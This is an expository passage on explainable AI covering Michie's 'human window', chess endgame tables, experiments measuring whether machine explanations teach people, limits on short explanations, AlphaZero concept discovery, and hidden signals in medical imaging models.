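This experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show how much either kind of example helped. The model was also wrong about half of the 36 images, far more than people would see with a good model. Still, the result is evidence that people who don't know a task can use some explanations to find mistakes.

Researchers could run a similar experiment on hotel reviews, giving some people a tutorial on why invented reviews lack detail and others an equally long text on something else. Within each group, some people would see only the model's label, and the rest would see the label with random highlights, real highlights, or real highlights and a sentence on why each word mattered. If people merely follow the label, real and random highlights should have the same effect on their judgments of right and wrong outputs. If poor intuition is the obstacle, the real highlights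 should help people spot errors only after the tutorial. If the highlights are at fault, the added sentences should also help people who had no tutorial. The reviews would need to include hotels outside Chicago, so that the model makes errors a well-informed reader could catch. To find out whether people read the explanations at all, researchers would need experiments that vary how much effort checking takes. A second test a week later, without any help, would show what people had learned.

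## How large an explanation can be before people cannot use it

The explanations in these experiments were small. Ten highlighted words take a few seconds to read, and the longest tutorial was a list of rules with some example reviews. None described everything the classifier does. A full description would need a weight for every word in the linear model's vocabulary, or more than a hundred million numbers for BERT. A traveller couldn't use either list to judge a review, so an explanation becomes too large for people to use at some size between ten highlighted words and these lists.

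### Memory, calculation and the human window

In *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning* (1982), Donald Michie, an early British machine learning researcher, placed a program outside the *human window* if it needs more memory or calculation than a person can manage. A patternless list of ten-digit codes needs too much memory, and multiplying two twenty-digit numbers without paper takes too much calculation for almost anyone.

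A program that plays chess endgames, the last stage of a game when few pieces remain, can fall on either side of the human window. It can store the right move for every position, which requires a huge memory and almost no calculation, or it can store only the rules of chess and work through every possible continuation, which requires little memory and a huge amount of calculation. A human expert remembers some patterns and calculates a few moves ahead. Van Emden and Vellino's *From Chinese Room to Human Window* analyses this trade-off between time and memory, and suggests that the window hints at what a machine's representations would have to be like for us to consider them equivalent to human thought.

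### Endgame tables

In *Human Window on the World* (1985), Michie describes a program for the chess ending of king and queen against king and rook, which Ken Thompson of Bell Telephone Laboratories presented in 1977. Thompson had no complete set of rules for this ending, so he had the machine compute what to play in all four million positions. This calculation works backwards from positions that are already won. It finds the positions from which the stronger side can reach one of them in a single move, then the positions where every move by the weaker side leads to one of these, and repeats both steps until it finds no more. The resulting table gives perfect play but contains no rules.

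Thompson also computed a table for two bishops against a knight. It has 121 million entries, so reading one entry a second, day and night, would take almost four years. The table contradicted the chess books by showing that the side with the bishops always wins, even against a famous defensive formation.

The endgame scholar A. J. Roycroft tried to learn this ending by querying the table at length. He published what he learned in his magazine, *EG*, and divided a sample winning line into five phases. *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (Michie and Hayes-Michie, 1988) reports that when researchers later tested him, he had mastered only part of the ending. Roycroft gave his own account in *Expert against Oracle* (1988), and *Ideas on Knowledge Synthesis Stemming from the KBBKN Endgame* (Michie and Bratko, 1987) discusses the same ending.

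Roycroft could get a perfect answer about any position from the table, but no explanation of it. His partial success therefore shows how far one expert could get by studying examples. He might have got further with a good explanation, but nobody could supply one.

Michie and Hayes-Michie then chose an ending they thought even harder, queen against two bishops. They sent thirteen grandmasters a winning line of 71 moves and asked them to divide it into phases. Only three replied, and all three asked to keep their comments private. Michie and Hayes-Michie suspected that the problem's complexity had awed the others. They call a domain "ultra-complex" when experts have no effective concepts for it and can't construct any. But the grandmasters may have had other reasons for not replying, and an expert's failure to find a concept is weak evidence that none exists.

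Some large tables can be replaced by short rules. There are 262,144 ways to place a white king, a white rook and a black king on a chessboard, and about a third are illegal if it is White's turn to move. Three conditions identify all the illegal ones: two pieces share a square, the kings are next to each other, or the black king is in check. A person can learn these conditions in a minute and classify any position without the table.

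Stephen Muggleton designed a program, CIGOL, to find rules like these from individual positions, with a person approving or rejecting each suggestion. In one session, the user entered two positions that were illegal because the kings were diagonally adjacent. CIGOL's first suggestion was too broad, and the user rejected it. It then proposed a new relation that held between rows 4 and 5 of the board and between rows 5 and 6, and the user named it "adjacent" when prompted.

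A named relation can replace a long list of separate cases, so a program might use one to bring a large table inside the human window. In this session, though, the user could name the relation because he already knew what adjacent rows were. If CIGOL had invented a relation that matched no human idea, its rule might have been just as short but much harder to understand.

### Weak, strong and ultra-strong learning

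*A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2023) summarises three criteria for machine learning that Michie proposed in 1988. A *weak* learner only has to improve its own performance as it sees more data. A *strong* learner must also express what it has learned in a form that people can understand, which Michie assumed would be symbolic. An *ultra-strong* learner must also teach people to do the task better. Later researchers specified that people must do better than they would by studying the examples alone.

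A neural network could outperform every human expert and still be a "weak" learner if nobody could extract anything from it.

Lai and colleagues compared their tutorials on fake hotel reviews with no tutorial, so their results don't establish ultra-strong learning. People who saw example reviews may have learned from the true labels rather than from the highlighted words. A fair test would give a second group the same reviews and labels without the highlighting.

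An explanation can also be understandable without teaching anyone the task. Baskar and colleagues count an explanation as intelligible if a person can confirm or refute it, or if it improves her performance. In one of their examples, a program classified an X-ray as not showing Covid and listed reasons. A senior radiologist objected that the explanation left out an opaque area in the right upper lung that was consistent with Covid. She understood the explanation, but she could refute it only because she could read the X-ray herself. For people who can't do the task, improved performance is better evidence that they have understood the explanation.

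### Measuring what an explanation teaches

Later trials measure the effect of an explanation as

E_ex = τ_ex − τ_h.

Here τ_h is the average score of people who have studied examples of the task, and τ_ex is the average score of a separate group who have studied the machine's explanation. Experimenters assign people to the groups at random. Both groups then answer new questions without looking back at what they studied. In practice, the group with explanations usually sees the examples too.

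Suppose four people study examples and get 5, 6, 6 and 7 out of 10, for an average of 0.6. Four others study an explanation and get 7, 8, 8 and 9, for an average of 0.8. Then

E_ex = 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2.

On a harder task, the people with examples get 4, 5, 5 and 6, and the people with the explanation get 3, 3, 4 and 4. Now

E_ex = 0.35 − 0.5 = −0.15.

The explanation has done harm, since these people would probably have scored higher without it. But if everyone would have scored 0.2 before studying anything, both groups still learned something, so comparing scores before and after would have made the explanation look helpful.

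A positive E_ex is necessary for ultra-strong learning but not sufficient, because a difference between two small groups can easily arise by chance. People answer the new questions without the machine, so they can't raise their scores by copying its outputs, as they could in the experiments in the previous section.

### Explanations that helped and explanations that did harm

Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues gave the first demonstration of ultra-strong learning in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning: Comprehensibility of Programs Learned with ILP* (2018). Inductive logic programming (ILP) learns logical rules from examples and background facts. Participants had to learn a relational concept, meaning one that depends on how things are connected. "Grandparent", a parent of someone's parent, is an everyday example. Participants could not work out the concept from examples, but those who received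 the program's definition could apply it correctly. Some concepts are therefore hard for people to discover but easy to use. In another experiment, people's understanding of a program depended on its complexity and on whether its relations had meaningful names.

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, tested whether explanations can harm people's performance as well as improve it. They first used noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) and found no consistent effect in three groups of participants. Many of the adults already played well, and the schoolchildren seemed overwhelmed by the information. The researchers therefore disguised the game as the Island Game, whose winning combinations correspond exactly to those of noughts and crosses, though few people would notice. Players take turns claiming nine territories on three islands, and a player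 wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource.

Participants chose moves in 15 positions, trained on nine more, and then chose moves in rotated and flipped versions of the original 15. After each training question, everyone learned which of two moves was right. One group also saw text and pictures explaining why, based on rules that an ILP program had learned. The main analysis covered 58 of the 90 people recruited online, 29 in each group, all with middling scores on the first test. A "pair" in the table below means two of the three territories needed to win, with the third still free.

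| Positions | The explained strategy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | Take the territory that completes a set of three | No difference between the groups |
| Win in two moves | Make two pairs at once while the opponent has none | The group with explanations did better (p = 0.028) |
| Win in three moves | Make one pair, so that the opponent has to block it, then make two pairs at once | The scores of the group with explanations fell (p = 0.005) |

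To account for this pattern, Ai and colleagues proposed a *cognitive window* with two limits. One concerns how hard a set of rules is to learn. They model a learner as someone who searches through all the rule sets she could build from the concepts she has, and set the limit on the size of this search at

B = mⁿ · p^((1+j)n),

where m is the number of patterns a rule can follow, p is the number of basic concepts, j is the greatest number of conditions in a rule, and n is the number of rules people can take in. In the Island Game, m is 4 and p and j are both 2, so each extra rule multiplies the number of possibilities by 32. Two rules give about 1,000 possibilities and four give about a million. The three-move strategy takes seven rules, which gives about 34 billion.

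The other limit is how hard the rules are to use. Ai and colleagues add up the symbols a person must keep track of at each step. A board counts as 10, one for each of its nine squares and one for the board itself, and working out a single legal move in one of their examples adds up to 34. They predict that an explanation won't help unless following it has a lower total than solving the problem from the basic rules of the game. The one-move explanation doesn't meet this condition, since it is only an instruction to look for a winning move, which people would do anyway. The two-move explanation does, because counting pairs is quicker than imagining every reply the opponent could make.

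By this measure, the three-move explanation also reduces the work of choosing a move. Ai and colleagues attribute the harm to its length, because people learned only part of it. This is plausible, since a player who remembered to make one pair but forgot the rest would often choose the wrong move.

The evidence that a limit exists is stronger than the evidence for its exact value. The researchers estimated how many rules people could take in by using participants' written descriptions of their own moves, which came from the same experiment that the limit was meant to explain. The estimate was two rules for the online group and four for a small group of students. But people can often do more than they can describe. No student who received explanations described the three-move strategy well, yet in 14 of the 19 cases where they tried to describe it, they had chosen the right move.

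The difference between the online workers and the students, if it holds up in larger samples, also means no single window will fit everyone. To find out whether an explanation is too long, a company would have to test it on the people who will use it.

### Longer texts that did not teach

Experts wrote the templates for the Island Game explanations by hand, and every new task would need new ones. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tried to automate the writing. An ILP program learned a strategy, two language models trained on computer code translated it into English, and a third language model combined the translations into one explanation. Three language models then scored the results, and the researchers checked the top quarter for errors.

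The strategy was for finding a faulty part in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. Each test divides the possible faults into two groups and reveals which group contains the real one. If a share p of the faults is in the smaller group, the test is expected to provide

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. With eight possible faults, a test that divides them four and four provides 1 bit. A test that separates one from the other seven provides only 0.54 bits, because it will usually leave seven possibilities. The best test therefore comes as close as possible to halving the list. Participants received a score of 1 for the most informative test available and 0 for one that would tell them nothing.

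Ai and colleagues analysed the results of 144 participants, after excluding six who took unusually long. Forty studied alone, 62 had explanations written by language models, and 42 had short explanations written by experts. All of them learned on circuits and saw feedback on their answers. They then chose tests for three kinds of problem that can all be solved by halving the possibilities: five problems with circuits, five with blocked water pipes, and five that involved finding a number in an ordered list.

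The explanations made no significant difference on circuits (p = 0.32), pipes (p = 0.85) or lists (p = 0.41). A trial of this size would often miss a gain smaller than about half a standard deviation, so they may have helped slightly. Yet language models acting as judges had rated the new explanations above the hand-written templates from earlier trials, including the ones for the Island Game, where the two-move explanation had measurably helped people.

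The judges also gave scores of 8, 6 and 9 to a text that described the wrong method. It told readers to count the parts before and after each test point, which works for a simple chain but not for a circuit with branches. The researchers rejected this text because they knew the right method, but the error would have been much harder to catch on a task that no person understood.

Length is a likely reason the correct texts didn't help. The experts explained in three sentences how to choose a test, essentially by picking the one whose smaller group is largest. The language model's version introduced a "Test Point Evaluator", a "Circuit Divider", a "Group Size Calculator" and an "Optimal Test Finder", then explained in five steps how to use them. Language models can read such a text without noticeable difficulty, so they may not rate it lower for its length.

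Among the 56 people who did well at first, those with the experts' texts outscored those who studied alone by about one standard deviation on circuits. This would fit the idea of a window, but the researchers call this analysis exploratory, and they tried several ways of dividing the participants. They also identified the 56 by their scores on the "first trial". If that was the first test question, the explanations could already have affected who was in the group. An experiment that varied only the length of the explanation would test the idea better.

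### Models with no short and accurate explanation

All of these trials had a short explanation and tested whether people could use it. Ai and colleagues leave open how anyone could establish that a model can't be explained at all. Some philosophers and computer scientists have argued that no explanation of certain systems can be both accurate and short enough for a person to use.

*The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (Humphreys, 2009) defines a process as *epistemically opaque* to someone at a given time if she does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, meaning the parts that matter to what she knows about it. The process is *essentially* opaque to her if her nature prevents her from knowing them all. A circuit she has not yet studied is opaque to her only for now. If every entry in the table for two bishops against a knight is relevant, the table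 is essentially opaque to any human.

Both definitions are relative to a particular kind of knower. A being with a better memory could know the whole table, so its opacity to people depends as much on their memory as on the table. The definitions also depend heavily on which elements are relevant. Someone who wants to play the ending well may not need the individual entries if a few rules would produce the same moves. We can use Humphreys's definition to work out what follows if no such rules exist, but we need another argument to show that they don't.

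*The Limits of AI Explainability: An Algorithmic Information Theory Approach* (2025) proves that any explanation significantly simpler than the model must give a different output from the model on some inputs. It measures simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that computes a function. If a much simpler explanation matched the model on every input, one could turn it into a program that computed the model's outputs and was shorter than the shortest such program, which is impossible.

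Most functions have no short description, which can be proved by counting. Suppose a model classifies cases as yes or no using ten yes-or-no features. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible cases, so a table of its answers takes 1,024 bits. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible tables but fewer than 2¹⁰¹⁴ descriptions shorter than 1,014 bits. So fewer than one table in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits, about 1 per cent of its length.

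Unlike a random table, a trained model that does well on new cases must have learned some pattern from the old ones, which makes a shorter description possible. The number of weights in a network is also a poor guide to the complexity of what it computes. A network with a million weights might only identify illegal chess positions, in which case the three conditions would describe its outputs completely. No procedure can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every function, so failing to find a short explanation doesn't prove that none exists.

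The argument has a different weakness as well, which is that a short description may still take far too much calculation to use. The endgame table for two bishops against a knight has a very short description, because a short program containing the rules of chess and Thompson's backward calculation will reproduce every entry. But the program is no use to a player at the board, who would have to do the whole calculation in her head. Description length covers only the memory side of Michie's window, so proving that a short description exists wouldn't prove that people could use it.

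### Giving up completeness

These arguments concern explanations that match a model exactly on every input. Most people who ask for an explanation want less than this, and there are several ways to give it to them.

An explanation can be shorter if it is approximate, but how much shorter depends on the model. If the 1,024 answers in the earlier example have no pattern, then by a standard result in information theory, describing them with 10 per cent errors still takes about 1 − H(0.1), or 53 per cent, of the original length. That is around 544 bits, which is too much to remember. If the answers follow a simple rule with scattered exceptions, the rule alone may be enough.

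But the exceptions to a rule may be the reason for using the model. Suppose a model is 95 per cent accurate and a rule agrees with it 90 per cent of the time. The rule may then be only 85 per cent accurate, by the inequality in the section on predicting a better model. If a doctor already makes the right diagnosis 85 per cent of the time, she could learn nothing from the rule, even though it describes the model quite well. Everything she could learn from the model might be in the 10 per cent of cases where the rule disagrees with it.

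A *local* explanation covers only cases similar to the one being explained. *The Limits of AI Explainability* argues that such explanations can be much simpler than a description of the whole model and still be accurate within their region. But the reader needs to know where that region ends. The rule about "bittersweet" did not help Hase and Bansal's students with cases outside its region. In a game, even a single move can be hard to explain locally, because the reason for it may appear only several moves later.

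Another approach is to build an explanation in layers. *Machine Intelligibility and the Duality Principle* (1996) argues that software which interacts with people should have a layer of knowledge, separate from the procedures beneath it, that they can question while the software runs. Roycroft's five phases are a layer of this kind. A player could first learn what each phase is for, then how to carry it out. Each lesson could then fit within the window, even if all the lessons together would not.

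Layers let people spread the learning over time, though they don't make the whole explanation shorter. In the Island Game, the two-move strategy takes one sentence to explain to a player who knows what a pair is, and the three-move strategy takes one sentence once she knows the two-move strategy well. The length of an explanation therefore depends on what the person has already learned. For this reason, Ai and colleagues suggest teaching small parts of a strategy in sequence. The trial had presented all three levels within nine training questions, which may have been too fast for people to master each level before they needed it for the next. Researchers have since taught chess grandmasters concepts taken from AlphaZero, and even the most basic layer of those concepts may be unfamiliar.

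Layering fails when a system has no useful intermediate concepts, or when people can't use the upper layer without the details below it. A phase called "improve the position of the bishops" would be short and accurate but wouldn't help a player who couldn't tell which positions were better. One can test for this by giving people only the upper layer and measuring E_ex.

An explanation can also answer a single question. "Who wins with two bishops against a knight?" has a one-line answer that needs none of the table's 121 million entries. Checking whether the table is correct is a separate problem, and reading every entry would not be a sensible way to do it. The only way Michie and Hayes-Michie knew to validate such a table was to build another from scratch and compare the two. Mathematicians have had to find comparable ways to trust computer-assisted proofs that are too long to read.

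For questions like these, few of the table's elements are epistemically relevant, so Humphreys's definition gives no reason to think that people can't know the answer. This is the best reply to the claim that large models can't be explained. A loan applicant, for example, rarely needs to know how a bank's program would treat every possible customer. But the reply doesn't help someone who wants to do everything the model does. A player who wants to win from any position without the table needs an answer for every position she might meet, and Roycroft learned only part of what she would need to know, even with unlimited access to the right moves.

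## When the model uses features or concepts that people lack

Even a short explanation is useless to someone who lacks the concepts it uses. Roycroft may have learned only part of the ending with two bishops against a knight because the remaining patterns matched nothing he knew. If so, a better summary of the table wouldn't have helped him much.

Been Kim, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, pictures this problem as two overlapping circles. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) label the circle of human concepts H and that of machine concepts M. The overlap, M∩H, contains the concepts that both have, H−M those that only people have, and M−H those that only machines have.

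The traveller thinks that people who invent a hotel stay have few specifics to offer. That idea is human-only, since the fake-review classifier has only weights for words. Hewitt and colleagues take their example of a machine-only concept from AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. In 2016, its 37th move in the second game against the champion Lee Sedol surprised even the best players. Hewitt and colleagues think AlphaGo may have detected a general pattern on the board that people have yet to understand. But one surprising move is weak evidence for a concept, because the program might only have calculated further ahead than anyone else.

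They also expect that even the concepts people and machines appear to share would differ on closer inspection. A model's internal measure of whether a review is positive may match a reader's judgment on most reviews but still depend on something she would never consider.

### Familiar ideas in AlphaZero

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who will win, with a search that looks ahead. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested whether its network contains ideas that chess players already have. They explain in their preprint (2021) that AlphaZero is a good test because it learned chess without seeing any human games, whereas other networks might pick up human concepts from human data.

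They used *probes*, simple formulas that estimate a concept's value from the network's activations, the numbers each layer produces for a given position. The researchers calculated the concept's value directly from the board, for example 1 if the player to move still has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They fitted a weighted sum of one layer's activations to these values on up to 100,000 positions and tested it on others. If the weighted sum predicts the concept much better than the same method applied to the bare position or to an untrained network, the trained network must have calculated something related to the concept.

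McGrath and colleagues tested 116 concepts of their own, along with parts of the formula that the chess program Stockfish uses to evaluate positions. Their probes could recover many of these at least partly. For many concepts, the probes were inaccurate until about step 32,000 of the million training steps, then improved quickly. Accuracy usually rose over roughly the first ten of the 20 layers, then levelled off.

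A probe can only find a concept that someone thought to look for, and it shows only a correlation, so AlphaZero might not use the concept to choose moves. Late in training, Stockfish's measures of threats and of material (the value of the pieces) also became harder to recover from the network. In the 12 positions where the probe's score for White most exceeded Stockfish's total score, White could capture Black's queen. The network may already have been accounting for a capture that Stockfish's formula leaves out.

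Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar decline within a single network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in the early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent in the deeper ones, which they describe as drifting towards "alien representations". They may be right, but a layer can lose a human concept without gaining an alien one. McGrath and colleagues note that AlphaZero's later layers may just be selecting a move, or may be calculating features outside the list of concepts.

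### A search for unfamiliar ones

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that nobody had specified in advance. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge, meaning it helps with a task and contains nothing irrelevant. In practice, they assume a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations. This direction is a list of weights, v, whose dot product with the activations measures how strongly the concept is present.

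They started from positions where AlphaZero and an earlier, slightly weaker version of it preferred different moves, since any concept behind the difference had probably come late in training. AlphaZero's search compares many possible continuations of each position. The researchers took the continuation it rated best and several that it rated worse, and looked for the simplest v that scored the best one at least as high at every step:

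minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t.

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the better and the worse continuation, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Keeping this sum small pushes most of the weights to zero. The problem is *convex*, so a solver cannot get stuck on a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall. For plans that work by avoiding something, the researchers reverse the inequality.

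Suppose a layer has only three activations, (3, 1, 2) in the better continuation and (1, 1, 4) in the worse one. Weights of zero would satisfy the inequality, so the better continuation must score at least 1 point more. The weights (0.5, 0, 0) meet this requirement with scores of 1.5 and 0.5, and so do (0, 0, −0.5) with scores of −1 and −2. A second comparison, between (2, 0, 3) and (0, 0, 3), rules out (0, 0, −0.5) because those weights give both continuations the same score. Real layers need many comparisons because they have many more activations, with 16,384 in one layer in the study.

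Many of the directions found this way represent ideas that players already know, or apply to only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether another network could learn from them. For each candidate direction, they collected *prototypes*, positions where that direction favours AlphaZero's plan. The student was an earlier training checkpoint of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20 per cent of the prototypes. They trained it on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. A control copy of the student, trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, improved less. This test eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

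The researchers next tested for novelty. They ran grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's own games through the network and extracted the main directions in which the activations varied for each set. They then tried to rebuild each v from a limited number of these directions. If the squared error is 0.5 with directions from the human games and 0.3 with directions from AlphaZero's, the novelty score is 0.2. They kept a concept only if its score was positive however many directions they used, which removed a further 27.1 per cent. About 17 of every thousand candidates would pass both tests.

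Neither test shows what people know or can learn. The student network had the same design as its teacher, so it may have learned easily from examples that would baffle a person. The novelty test measures which ideas appear in human games, so an idea could count as new even if grandmasters understood it but rarely had the chance or the nerve to play it.

### What four grandmasters learned

The final test used four of the world's best players, all current or former world champions in some form of the game. Each player chose a move in puzzles from three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same positions with AlphaZero's preferred continuations and solved new puzzles from the same concepts. They never saw a name or description of any concept.

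| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four players improved, and their combined score rose from 25 to 47 per cent. (The preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), gives the fourth player's final score as 44 per cent, which would be 7 of 16.) An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure how well the players could predict AlphaZero. Higher scores also reflect better chess to the extent that AlphaZero's moves were the best available.

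In one position, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack the black king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook (Rxh5). According to the preprint, the grandmaster who saw the puzzle played this move. AlphaZero instead moved its queen to c1 (Qc1) to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. This relieved the pressure on the black king and gave Black time to respond, but it was the only plan that kept White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warn that any label oversimplifies it.

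The evidence that the players learned these concepts is limited. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but the counts of rises and falls imply a standard error of at least 0.32. Even with the larger figure, chance alone probably doesn't explain the gain.

A bigger problem is the lack of a control group. The researchers acknowledge that studying AlphaZero's answers may simply have prompted the players to look for strange moves. They controlled for something similar in the student network by training a copy on random positions, but they had no grandmasters study random positions. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, names Vladimir Kramnik as one of the four. He also co-wrote the earlier study of AlphaZero, so at least one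 player already knew its style well. Without a comparison group, the result falls short of ultra-strong machine learning.

The Lichess post also questions whether the players lacked any concepts. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, which tempts Black to push a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. With the pawn on h6, White can later sacrifice the queen and come out ahead, but the same sacrifice loses if the pawn is still on h7. Provoking a weakness is a familiar idea, so the grandmaster may have known the concept and only missed a move deep in the calculation.

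This is a good objection. Schut and colleagues list computing power as one source of superhuman play, but say they want to study new knowledge and new ways of reasoning instead. An experimenter could help separate these sources by asking players which moves they considered. If a player considered the queen's retreat and rejected it, she probably miscalculated or misjudged it. If she never considered it, a missing concept is more likely, and studying the prototypes should lead her to start considering such moves.

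### Reading sex from the retina

Some medical models use signals that doctors did not know were there. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* mentions, for example, that networks can use knee X-rays to predict how much pain patients feel. In *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs via Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2018) trained a network on photographs of the back of the eye, and it could tell men from women with an AUC of 0.97. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen man a higher "male" score than a randomly chosen woman, so guessing gives 0.5. Eye doctors do not normally try to tell a patient's sex from such a photograph, and had no established way to do it.

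People can see at least part of the signal. According to *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters in elementary school*, a simple statistical model reached an AUC of 0.779 in young adults using measurements such as the colour around the optic disc, the shape of the disc and the paths of the blood vessels. Women's discs were more oval, for example, and one of their arteries ran closer to the centre of vision. In a letter about that work, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) noted that nobody had yet replicated the 0.97. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) have since trained their own model in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*.

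In *Artificial Intelligence, Explainability, and the Scientific Method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) used a network's explanations to look for further differences between men's and women's retinas. They trained the network to recognise sex from photographs of the retina, studied visualisations of what affected its output, and listed 14 possible differences. Nine held up in a separate set of photographs, and five of those held up again in another. For example, men's blood vessels had a greater total length and more branches, and the area around the optic disc was darker in men.

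They then taught these differences to 26 ophthalmologists. Before the training, the group could tell men's retinas from women's no better than chance. Afterwards, they improved by more than two and a half standard deviations. The same people took both tests, so practice may explain some of the gain, but probably not most of it, since ophthalmologists look at retinas throughout their careers without learning to do this.

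People would probably not have learned the task from the heat maps alone. Researchers had to turn the coloured patches into definite claims, such as "men have more branches", and test these on patients whose sex they knew. More than half of the claims failed. The rest describe f, the real relation between a retina and a patient's sex, and would be useful even if the network relied on something else. To find out whether they also describe g, researchers would have to alter the vessels in a photograph and see whether the network's output changed.

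### Reading race from X-rays

A similar search has been much less successful with X-rays. Radiologists generally believe that a patient's race is almost impossible to see in these images. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022), networks predicted patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays with AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99. They did nearly as well on chest CT scans (0.87 to 0.96) and somewhat worse on mammograms (0.81). The X-ray results held up on image collections not used in training.

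Gichoya and colleagues first looked for a familiar feature that might explain this. Body-mass index predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and the patients' recorded diseases gave at most 0.61. Models combining age, sex, disease and build reached about 0.65. Removing bone-density information from the X-rays made little difference.

They then tried to locate the signal in the image:

| Change to the chest X-rays | What happened |
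|---|---|
| Keeping only fine detail, until no anatomy was visible to a person | Performance remained high |
| Shrinking the image to 4 × 4 pixels | Still better than guessing |
| Adding noise | AUC of 0.74 to 0.80 |
| Blurring | AUC of 0.64 to 0.72 |
| Covering the regions that heat maps marked as important | AUC of 0.67 or more |
| Removing any one square of a 3 × 3 grid | Little effect |
| Keeping only one square of the grid | In most cases, almost as good as the whole image |

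The results for the grid show why the usual explanations fail here. Suppose all nine squares contain the same signal, and any one of them is enough for the prediction. Removing one square then changes nothing, so a method that judges importance by such removals would score every square at zero. A heat map could mark the whole chest or an arbitrary part of it, and neither would show a radiologist what to look for.

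Some of the signal may come from how the images were made rather than from the patients' bodies. In *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, Lotter (2024) examined two widely used collections and found that technical settings for taking and processing the images influenced the networks' predictions of race. He attributes this partly to existing biases in the hospitals' data. Hospitals can share habits, such as when they use portable machines, so networks could rely on differences in how images were made and still work on images from another hospital. Gichoya and colleagues had argued that the networks didn't rely on such local differences because they also worked on images from elsewhere.

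*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* describes models that predicted age and sex accurately from heart ultrasound videos, including videos from other institutions. Their predictions of race were less accurate and transferred poorly. The experiments suggest that the models predicted race indirectly, from other characteristics that differ between racial groups in large populations.

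Technical settings probably don't explain everything, since Lotter found only that they have an influence. But accuracy that people can't explain isn't enough to show that a model has found a concept they lack. The X-ray networks may be combining dozens of small differences in disease, build and equipment that are related only by their correlation with race. Learning to see these differences would not make a radiologist better at medicine, but she and the developer need to know whether a network uses them to diagnose disease and whether they will also be present at the next hospital.

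### Do capable models arrive at human concepts?

Cases like these may not steadily become rarer as models improve. *Chris Olah's Views on AGI Safety* (Hubinger, 2019) reports a guess about the trend, not based on measurements, by Olah, a pioneer of research on the inner workings of neural networks. In his view, very simple models are easy to understand, and somewhat stronger ones are harder because their concepts are muddled. Models near human level may become easier again as their concepts sharpen, but beyond that he expects "increasingly alien abstractions".

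The *natural abstraction hypothesis* gives a reason to expect people and models to share more concepts. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, starts from the idea that for most things, only a small summary of the details matters at a distance. Someone using a tank of gas can ignore the positions of the molecules and use its temperature and pressure. If the world determines which summaries are useful, people and many kinds of machine should learn roughly the same ones. On this view, AlphaZero came to represent check and material because any good chess player needs them.

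An experiment with photographs provides evidence against a strong version of the hypothesis. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues gave each picture in a collection a new label chosen at random. They then altered each picture so that a trained network would classify it under the new label, though people would hardly notice the change. A picture of a dog, for example, might be altered and labelled "cat". To a person, nearly every label was wrong. Yet a new network trained only on these pictures correctly classified about 63 per cent of unaltered photographs, where guessing among the ten classes would give 10 per cent.

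The new network must have learned to recognize cats from the tiny alterations, because the pictures labelled "cat" in its training data showed dogs. The alterations therefore contained patterns that distinguish cats in ordinary photographs, even though people do not perceive them. A faithful explanation of a network that uses such patterns might look like noise, and making it clear would mean leaving them out. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that to get explanations that make sense to people, researchers have to influence what the model learns during training.

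Hewitt and colleagues also reject the idea that larger models will close the gap. They grant that it may have seemed to narrow while machines were catching up with people, but they expect superhuman machines to widen it, since "we do not yet know how to do what we can't". This does not quite follow, because a program can be superhuman through speed alone. For example, a program that finds the shortest route through fifty cities can do so using only ideas that people can understand.

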